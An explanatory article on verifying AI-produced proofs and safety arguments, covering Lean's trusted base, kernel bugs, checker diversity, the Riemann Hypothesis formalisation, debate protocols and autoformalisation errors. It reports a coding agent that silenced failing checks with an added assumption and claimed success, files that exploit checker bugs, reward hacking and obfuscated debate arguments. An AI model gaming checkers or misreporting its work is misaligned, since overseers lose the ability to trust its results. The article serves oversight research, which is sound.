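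In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. A `sorry` anywhere in the chain shows up as `sorryAx`, and an axiom that the author added shows up under its own name. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who claim to have proved something, says the list should contain only the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Anything else on it calls for an explanation. The list fits on one line and is one of the few parts of a formal proof that an outsider can read.

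An honest author can rely on that report, but a dishonest one might fake it, because Lean is a full programming language and a file can run code while Lean is building it. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the instructions for checking a Lean proof about error-correcting codes, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the proof's own files can spoil the verification or destroy files. It is safer to export the proof as a plain list of statements and terms, which can't run code, and give that list to a separate checker.

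### Comparing the theorem with a trusted copy

A dishonest or careless author can also change what the words in the theorem mean. If the author defines "total spending" as always 0, the theorem that total spending never exceeds 100 is trivially true, but its statement looks exactly as it should. The Lean community's checklist mentions files that redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

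In May 2025, Rute (2025) proposed an official tool to guard against such tricks, because the existing tools had no official support and might rely on buggy components. One of these, SafeVerify, compares two compiled files. A public leaderboard for AI provers has used it to check some entries, according to Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, later built an official tool called Comparator.

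Reservoir's *Comparator* page explains how it works. The person who doubts a result supplies a *challenge* file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the person claiming the result supplies a *solution* file. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted area meant to keep a program from tampering with the rest of the machine, and exports both as data. It then confirms three things:

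- The theorem, and every definition it uses, is the same in both files.
- The proof uses only the axioms that the doubter allows.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

The page also lists what the doubter must still trust. The challenge file and everything it imports must be right. The doubter must not have built the solution on the same machine beforehand, because hostile code in the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox, the kernel, the operating system and the hardware must all work.

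Comparator can't check whether a challenge states the intended problem. In one example from its documentation, the solver must fill in a blank with a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Whoever set the challenge wants "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation requires a further check, perhaps by a person, whenever a challenge contains such a blank.

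### Bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026

The kernel, which for years looked like the safest part of the trusted base, has a worse record in Lean 4 than it had in Lean 3. According to *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's paper on a checker of the same name, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. In Lean 4, the current version, Carneiro found and fixed one soundness bug while proving parts of the kernel correct, and in July 2026 the developers had to release two urgent corrections within a week.

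The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that was fixed on 22 July. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had cruder ways to fake a result. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

The bug fixed on 28 July did affect them. Three days earlier, Ramana Kumar had published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The file contained no `sorry`. Kiran Gopinathan traced the "disproof" to a kernel bug and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers pushed a fix one hour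 after he reported it, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which the user skybrian excerpted on a discussion forum.

Bugs like these are unlikely to have affected theorems that people proved in good faith, because only an unusual, specially constructed file triggers them. But an AI system that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work gets the same reward for exploiting a bug as for a valid proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a coding agent that added an assumption to silence the checks its program failed, then reported success. A developer who trains a model to produce safety proofs should expect it to find whatever weaknesses the checker has.

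### What several checkers add

The usual defence is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different programmers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, some of them variants of one another, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, COBOL and Fortran. It tests them on both valid and invalid proofs. The official kernel passed all of these tests. Carneiro's lean4lean accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs but wrongly rejected seven valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is less harmful than accepting an invalid one, because it wastes time but doesn't certify anything false.

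Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. Those six include two pairs of closely related programs. None of the nine was used in the published checks of the Riemann Hypothesis proof, but their errors show that separate programs can share a mistake.

Suppose each checker has a 1% chance of missing a particular false proof. If their errors are unrelated, two checkers will both miss it one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each checker's errors come from a flaw they all share, the chance that both miss it is about 0.11%, or roughly one in 900. Adding another hundred checkers would not bring that chance below one in 1,000.

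Separately written checkers can still share flaws. Some share code, though the arena entry *Checker "kiota"* describes its checker as "not a nanoda fork", meaning that its author did not start from the code of nanoda, a popular checker written in Rust. An error in an exported file would affect every checker that reads it. The checkers also all implement the same logic with the same axioms, so if those contained a contradiction, even a perfect checker would accept a proof of a false statement.

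Using several checkers gives limited protection against someone who is trying to cheat, even if the checkers' bugs are unrelated. Nanoda did not have the kernel bug of 28 July, but it had a different one that its developers had only just fixed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. Calculations like the one above assume that errors happen by chance, but an attacker can look for a weakness in each checker and combine them. Each additional checker still makes this harder, because the attacker has to find one more bug.

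### Checkers that come with a proof

Another defence is to use a *verified checker*, which comes with a formal proof that it accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. This removes most, but not all, programming errors from the trusted base.

Philipp's project shows where errors can remain. It concerns automated solvers, which are programs that decide, for example, whether any input can break a security policy. AI agents wrote checkers for the solvers' answers and proved the checkers correct. When Philipp introduced errors on purpose, one altered checker still passed verification even though it printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof, because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message reporting it. Philipp has since extended the proof to cover the message, and he publishes each checker with a *trust manifest*, a list of everything a user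 must still take on trust. An outsider could reasonably ask any company for such a list.

Even a correctly programmed checker cannot be trusted if the rules of its logic are inconsistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose Lean could prove, from its own axioms, that a checker for the whole of Lean never accepts a false statement. Then the checker would never accept a contradiction, so Lean would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, that is possible only if Lean is inconsistent, in which case it can prove anything and the proof is worthless. Anyone who proves such a checker sound must therefore assume something that Lean's own axioms do not provide.

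Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* recalls that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building bigger sets. In January 2026, the soundness proof for Lean's logic still existed only in informal form, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the summary of a POPL 2026 talk.

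Set theorists have studied inaccessible cardinals for decades without finding a contradiction, and finding one would raise much bigger concerns than a purchasing agent's budget. For a safety claim, the assumption that these cardinals are consistent is probably the least worrying item in the trusted base, and the file that states the theorem is the most worrying.

### The Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026

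When Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he posted a four-page note and the Lean code but no proof that a person could read, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians therefore had almost nothing to go on except the code. Alpöge said a full written version would be unreadable and mentioned a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. That figure may be unreliable, because IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later apologised for a joke about it. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

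So the author could not vouch for the proof the way mathematicians normally do, and the code was too long for anyone else to read, at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files.

Most of the checking took about a day, though Hindustan Times had expected it to take weeks. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors, ran several checkers and published a detailed log. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and the Russian news article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) summarise the log. In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the mathematics library, listed the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs used.

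| Checker | Written in | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Named in the joint statement; Sutherland's second pass over the full export was still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the proof in about 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files; five first hit a limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it |
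| con-ron | Rust | Named in the joint statement, with no time reported |

Compiling a Lean file normally sends its theorems through the official kernel, so the unfinished pass is less of a gap than it sounds. According to Mint (2026), which quotes the joint statement, con-leche and con-ron come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. If those proofs cover all of Lean's logic, then by Gödel's theorem they must rest on an assumption from outside that logic.

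The communities also ran the checkers on an inert export, so that no hidden code in Alpöge's files could interfere. Dozens of people independently built the library and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, a Slovak news agency report. This makes it very unlikely that one compromised or faulty computer produced the result. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

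All of this would have been worthless if the library had proved the wrong theorem. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which helped the checkers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement, and Mathlib's maintainers had checked it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proves this statement and four others that he had listed. Sutherland found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. He also tested whether the library could prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, since a badly worded definition would probably make some of those proofs fail.

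A company that proves its purchasing agent safe will rarely have such a reference to compare its specification with. It usually writes the specification itself, after designing the product, and is unlikely to find dozens of volunteers to spend a weekend checking it.

The joint statement certifies that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", referring to the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library also contains the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, and Sutherland's checks included its theorems. These theorems do not cover the broader classes of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

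Understanding AI wrote that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, but it omits the possibility of a wrong statement or an inconsistent logic. Checkers can also be made to fail together deliberately, as Kumar showed in July with a file that exploited two of them. Still, a false proof would now have to get past at least five checkers, two of them verified, and Mathlib's maintainers would have to miss any error in the statement. No refereed proof of comparable length has been checked as thoroughly.

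Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the hypothesis without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it when Understanding AI described the case. They can follow his reasoning but don't yet know whether it is right, whereas people knew within a day that Alpöge's proof was correct without knowing why it worked.

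Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science. It therefore could not award the prize before late 2028. By early December it had not decided whether an AI-assisted proof qualifies. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", IBTimes Australia reports. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited that the problem had been solved but called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

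## Interactive proofs and debate: checking an argument too long to read

A program can check all 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof because every line follows fixed rules. An AI system that argues that its own plan is safe will mostly use ordinary language, which such a program can't check, and its argument may be too long for any person to read. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied a similar problem, in which someone with little time has to check a claim by someone with far more computing power. The checker can't read everything, so they ask questions that a liar can't reliably answer.

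### Testing a prover with coin tosses

In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with little computing power questions a *prover* who has a lot and may be lying. The standard first example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

Compare a ring of six points with a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours, but they are not isomorphic, because no path leads from one triangle to the other. Anyone can see this in graphs so small. With 100 points, the number of ways to match up the two graphs has 158 digits, so trying them all is impossible. If a prover claims that two large graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier can test the claim like this:

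1. Toss a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. Shuffle the labels on its points at random and show the prover the result.
3. Ask the prover which graph it came from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either one gives the same copies with the same probabilities, so the prover can only guess the result of the coin flip. A false claim therefore survives k rounds with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about 1 in a million after 20.

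The verifier becomes almost certain that the graphs are not isomorphic without having seen a proof. The test works only if the coin toss stays secret, because a prover who could see it would pass even if the graphs were isomorphic.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the same approach works for any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Complexity theorists call this class PSPACE.

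*Probabilistically checkable proofs* require no conversation between prover and verifier. The prover writes the proof in a redundant code that spreads any mistake over a large share of the text, and the verifier reads a few places at random. Three bits are enough for a meaningful check, according to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). If each check caught a false proof half the time, a verifier who ran 20 checks would read 60 bits and miss a false proof about once in a million times. A verifier who read three random lines of an ordinary proof with one false line among 17 million would find the mistake about once in six million attempts.

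These methods need an exact definition of a right answer, such as the code of a program that recognises one. The main test of an AI system's plan is human judgement, which nobody has as code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a black box that gives verdicts but can't be inspected. They point out that both theorems are false for calculations that consult a black box, so they add a second prover who tries to expose the first one's errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) keeps a single prover and extends interactive proofs to some of these calculations.

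### Two debaters and one invoice

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of using competing provers for AI safety. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which said the most true and useful things, and one debater's win is the other's loss. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument instead of having to compare everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

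Debate can save an enormous amount of reading. Suppose the purchasing agent has made eight purchases. Alice claims that they cost 95 in total, and Bob claims 105. The debaters narrow down the dispute by comparing running totals:

1. After four purchases both say 50, so they disagree about the last four.
2. After six, Alice says 65 and Bob says 75, so they disagree about the fifth or the sixth.
3. After five both say 60, so they disagree about the sixth.

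The judge looks at the sixth invoice, which is for 15, not 5, and Bob wins. Three halvings are enough for eight purchases because 2³ = 8. An argument of 17 million steps is slightly longer than 2²⁴ (16,777,216) steps, so 25 halvings could locate one false step in it.

But this works only if both debaters can assess each half. Bob has to know the right total at every midpoint. If he knew only that 95 was wrong, he couldn't say which half contained the mistake.

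Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE, even when the judge has little time. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and replaces the human judge with a program that always gives the right verdict. They present it as an analogy, not a prediction about real AI systems.

### When nobody can find the false step

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people played the debate game against each other, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

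They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice then splits her claim in two, saying that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one half is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, which nobody has found. If the dispute covered 17 million steps and Bob had to guess at each of the 25 halvings, his chance of guessing correctly every time would be about one in 34 million.

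Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because Alice's argument looks so unlike an honest one. Their physics debates were more worrying because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the main answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then repeats the process. If ten such claims are unrelated, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand. Bob can be sure that at least one claim is false, but each looks as likely to be true as false.

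The judge can hardly tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one by checking steps, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is correct too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are fairly short or that would still hold despite a few mistakes.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by giving up the halving. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Bob can go through the steps one at a time, so he no longer has to find a mistake in something he can't assess.

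The theorem covers any question that a person could settle by checking a written argument of T steps, if the debaters can write out the whole argument and predict how a person would judge each step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which can't coordinate their answers. The honest debater then needs time roughly proportional to T × log T and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

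People often disagree, so a second version of the theorem treats human judgement as probabilistic. For example, Alice, an AI system reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, might exclude a study as flawed and predict that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. This version also assumes a limit, K, on how much small shifts in the raters' answers can affect the final conclusion. If no rating shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points.

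"A constant amount of human judgement" can still be a large amount. With K = 1, the formula in the printed protocol gives about 20 million human judgements on the one disputed step, and the honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60%. Researchers rarely try to minimise the numbers in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the second version in Lean, mainly to learn the language, they write. The Lean proof uses different constants from the paper, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the Lean ones. Irving (2023) announced the proof to other Lean users in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, with an image of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who later went through OpenAI's manuscripts, asked, perhaps as a joke, whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five.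 Irving explained that they were probabilities of success and called his statement of the theorem "pretty lazy". The printed paper gives the soundness as 2/5 because it uses the probability that the judge accepts a false claim, while the Lean version uses the probability that the judge rejects one. An outsider could easily mistake this difference for a contradiction.

### Estimating where the mistake might be

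Writing everything out is often impossible. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation, while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) therefore goes back to splitting claims into parts but gives Bob an easier job.

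Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She earns a reward in each round if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error. Her prediction is tested by comparing Bob's new estimates with his earlier ones, until the last round, when a human judges one small claim.

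Suppose Alice offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice checks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point. Alice gains almost nothing by pointing out such a small error, so Bob can defeat her argument without finding the false subclaim.

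The theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice. In the current version, d is the depth of the debate, P is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and ρ is a limit on how fast errors grow from one level to the next.

- If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim, and errors stay within the limit ρ, then her expected reward for honesty is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
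- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her expected reward below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small margin. He needs more computing power than she does, but only by a limited factor, as long as each claim has few subclaims.

Alice therefore gets more reward by being right more often. She will answer fewer than 5% of questions wrongly if each of the two conditions for an honest Alice fails on at most 1% of questions, and if training gets close enough to an equilibrium in which neither debater can do much better.

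The number of debates that training needs before it gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, so the limit ρ matters a great deal. Suppose a claim rests on five studies and Bob's probability for each is off by one point. If all five have to be right, the errors can add up to five points, so ρ is 5. If a majority is enough, and all five are in fact right, three would have to fail together for the claim to fail, and ρ is only 5/3. With ten levels (d = 10), training needs about 9.8 million debates in the first case and 165 in the second.

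In a mathematical proof, every step has to be right. For a proof of 17 million steps split in half 25 times, ρ is 2, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, debates, twice the number of steps. The method therefore helps little with such proofs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for less exact ones.

### What an outsider has to accept

Hardly anyone outside complexity theory can check these theorems, and specialists have made mistakes. The main theorem in an earlier version of the prover-estimator paper contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the paper to general readers. None of the first 17 comments on the announcement mentions the error, although several commenters work on debate. The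 revision's acknowledgements thank the proof checker Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete versions of the proof.

Even if the proof is correct, an outsider has to accept several assumptions it doesn't establish, and those comments are a better guide to them than the mathematics. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes they have the same abilities, and that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against. He was surprised that the paper hadn't explained this more directly. The theorem therefore wouldn't cover a developer who used a new model as Alice and an older one as Bob.

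Another reader asked about systematic human bias, such as a tendency to reject any claim that sounds negative. Irving agreed this is a big issue. The theorem treats whatever the human judge decides as the truth, so it can't protect against a judge who is consistently wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests a related weakness by changing the style of each debater's turn while keeping the facts and conclusions the same.

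The theorem also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that ordinary training would produce him. The proof constructs him with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the true answers at each step. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a system that is wrong on fewer than 5% of them could still be wrong on the ones that matter most for safety.

Arguments by majority need pieces of evidence that are independent of each other, and the debate itself can't test whether they are. If five studies share a faulty dataset, all five may be wrong. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* explores this weakness. Its author is in much the same position as an outsider, since they don't work on debate and published the post partly because no specialist had checked the reasoning.

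Beth Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post, and that the paper's title was "a bit misleading". Her comment is probably the most useful one for someone who can't follow the proof, because she had described the problem that, according to the title, the protocol avoids. Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves say that a full safety case based on debate still has "a lot more holes to fill".

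### Experiments with weak judges

Guan and Hou call their experiment in *When Debate Fails* the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used long reading tasks whose answers a program can check, and rewards that closely matched the theory. The incentives still went wrong. The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, so one failed attempt doesn't refute it, but it is evidence against assuming that training will reach one by itself.

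Most other experiments use simpler debates, with a weaker AI model in place of the human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges that start with a right or a wrong belief. With Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, as the judge, debate pushed both groups further towards what they already believed:

| Type of debate | Judges who began with a correct belief | Judges who began with a wrong belief |
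|---|---|---|
| Within one subtopic | +2.02 points | −5.05 points |
| Across subtopics | +7.58 points | −9.09 points |

These changes in accuracy roughly cancelled out, so debate did no better overall than *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues without an opponent. The average alone would not show the harm to judges who started out wrong, who most need help. Since people did correct themselves, an AI judge may be a poor stand-in for a human one.

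Weak judges may do better if the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers only this pair of models, because results for a second pair hardly varied with the judge. Cooperation is also a safety risk, since two systems that share a false belief or a reason to hide something may agree on a wrong answer.

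These experiments changed how models argued, but not how developers trained them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies debate during training, when a model may learn to please the judge instead of solving the problem. The experimenters weakened the judge until it couldn't solve the problems itself, then compared three formats: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and Alice followed by Bob with a reply from Alice. With each extra turn, the judge stayed more reliable and the trained model became more accurate. With three turns, the weak judge nearly matched the accuracy a standard judge achieved with two. The standard judge gained nothing from the third turn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also separates the effects of individual turns by including debates that stop after the critic's first objection.

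Another approach drops the opponent and trains the prover to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Earlier training of this type resulted in accuracy of about 60%, compared with 80% without it, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that the checker can verify it. The solver doesn't change during this training, so its accuracy doesn't fall.

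The rewritten solutions were easier to follow, but the experimenters have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. Readers also have to trust the translator, because a clear explanation may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. A theorem in the same paper links equilibria of the training game to faithful translators, but as with prover-estimator debate, real training may not reach an equilibrium.

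## Checking that the theorem proved is the claim announced

An AI system may change the reasoning in a solution when rewriting it for human readers, or the meaning of a claim when translating it into Lean. Lean's kernel can't detect either change because it has no access to the original text. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the claim in ordinary language, and only someone who understands both can judge whether it does.

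*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example in which an AI system translating "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into Lean mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both statements can be proved, so Lean accepts the result. A Lean expert who never saw the original sentence would not notice the mistake, and neither would someone who saw it but can't read Lean.

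### How often AI translations change the meaning

*Autoformalisation* is the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIProver*, list four properties that a good translation must have:

- Lean accepts the code.
- The proof contains no placeholders such as `sorry`.
- The formal theorem states exactly what the original states, with no added assumptions or missing conditions.
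- The formal proof follows the strategy of the original proof.

Lean can check the first two. The other two need a judge who compares the code with the original text, and Jana and colleagues write that no reliable automatic check exists yet for the fourth.

AI systems are much better at writing Lean code that compiles than at preserving the meaning of the original statement. On ShadowBench, a set of research-level statements that Jana and colleagues cite, the best agent produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the statements but had the right meaning for only 11.2%. If all the correct translations compiled, about four in five of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Special tools help. On Jana and colleagues' own benchmark, their system raised the share of correct results from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 41.9% to 79.8%, which still left about one theorem in five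 wrong or unfinished.

In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI agents had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote experienced Lean users who examined some of the results. For one book, Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements, but one user could not find any without a fatal error. Another found that the algebraic geometry the agents had proved was exactly what Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments on particular books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. But Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems, and those checks missed errors that a Lean expert noticed quickly.

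### Four derivatives or five

The best-known dispute about faithfulness concerns the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up in three dimensions, and that mathematicians had confidence in the result because Lean had checked it. OpenAI then published a paper and the Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that this material narrowed the original claim and that OpenAI would not claim the $1 million prize.

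OpenAI describes the code as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" its paper. A reader could easily take this to mean that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis and colleagues described two places where the code and the paper differ.

The first is a lemma about functions on a square whose opposite edges join up. Given a function F, the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction equals F. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives. The bound uses m + 4 derivatives of F in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean code.

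The extra derivative makes the Lean version weaker. Suppose F is a ripple that repeats 100 times across the square. Each derivative multiplies the ripple's size by 2π × 100, or about 628. Apart from constant factors, the Lean limit is therefore about 628 times looser than the paper's, and the gap grows as the ripples get finer.

The two versions require different numbers of derivatives because their proofs use different sums. Both proofs break F into waves and must show that a sum over infinitely many waves is finite. Finding φ can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of roughly k, which uses up one derivative, and the m derivatives of φ use up m more. With m + 4 derivatives, the terms of the sum shrink like 1/k³, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a cruder sum whose terms shrink like 1/k⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

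The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. Both versions bound the effect of pressure on the difference between the two solutions. The paper's bound depends on how large the difference is, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply the difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier fact instead, which adds the extra term. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

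They also asked GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's own models, about both passages, and it described each mismatch in less than four minutes. They told it which passage they suspected each time, so this isn't evidence that it would have found the mismatches on its own. But an outsider who can name a suspicious passage may get a useful first opinion this way.

### The theorem, the Lean proof and the written proof

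Neither mismatch shows that OpenAI is wrong about the Navier-Stokes equations. Bastounis and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The theorem, its Lean proof and its written proof are separate, and different people or programs have to check them.

The kernel has checked the Lean proof, but someone who understands both Lean and fluid equations has to check that the formal theorem is the right one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks it is. The Lean code follows a different argument from the written proof in places, so only readers can check the written proof.

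An example from Bastounis and colleagues shows that a formal proof can differ from the written proof it is supposed to check. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the wrong formula, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but the wrong formula gives −1. The model produced a Lean proof with the right formula, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the written argument would have believed a false equation.

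Such mistakes are likely because, in autoformalisation, the AI system usually revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the written proof. The system therefore succeeds equally well whether it translates the written argument, repairs it or replaces it.

OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times. That is plausible, but it concedes the main point, because checking one proof doesn't check the other. Someone who only wants to know whether a blow-up can happen can rely on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma from the paper can't cite the Lean check to support it.

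The same problem would arise if a company published a Lean proof alongside a readable explanation of why its guard is safe. A regulator might find the explanation convincing and trust it because Lean had accepted the proof. If the two arguments differ, the regulator would be relying on an argument that Lean's kernel never checked.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the much stronger claim that faithful autoformalisation is even harder than the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case.

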